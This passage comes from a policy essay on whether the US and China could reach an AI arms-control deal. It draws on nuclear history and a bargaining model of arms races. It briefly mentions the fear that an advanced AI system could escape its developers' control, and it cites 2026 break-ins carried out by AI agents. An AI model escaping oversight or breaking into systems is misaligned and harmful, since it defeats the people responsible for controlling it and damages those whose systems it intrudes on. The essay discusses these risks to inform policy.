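The possible danger from AI itself has no close parallel in the earlier cases. A missile does nothing until someone launches it, but some researchers fear that an advanced AI system could escape its developers' control. The Center for American Progress urged both governments to discuss that danger, and ways to slow AI development, at their September meeting. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, also argues that neither country should race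 ahead without engaging the other.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a shared danger of this kind raises S, the amount both sides save by avoiding a race. A large enough S could make a deal worthwhile even if denial had not raised the cost of competing, but leaders would first have to believe in the danger. McGuire notes that Washington and Moscow signed their first nuclear agreements within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and that China never had such a scare. After the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, Washington and Beijing announced they would set up a channel for AI incidents. It would be roughly equivalent to the 1963 hotline, but they have agreed on nothing like the test ban that followed it.
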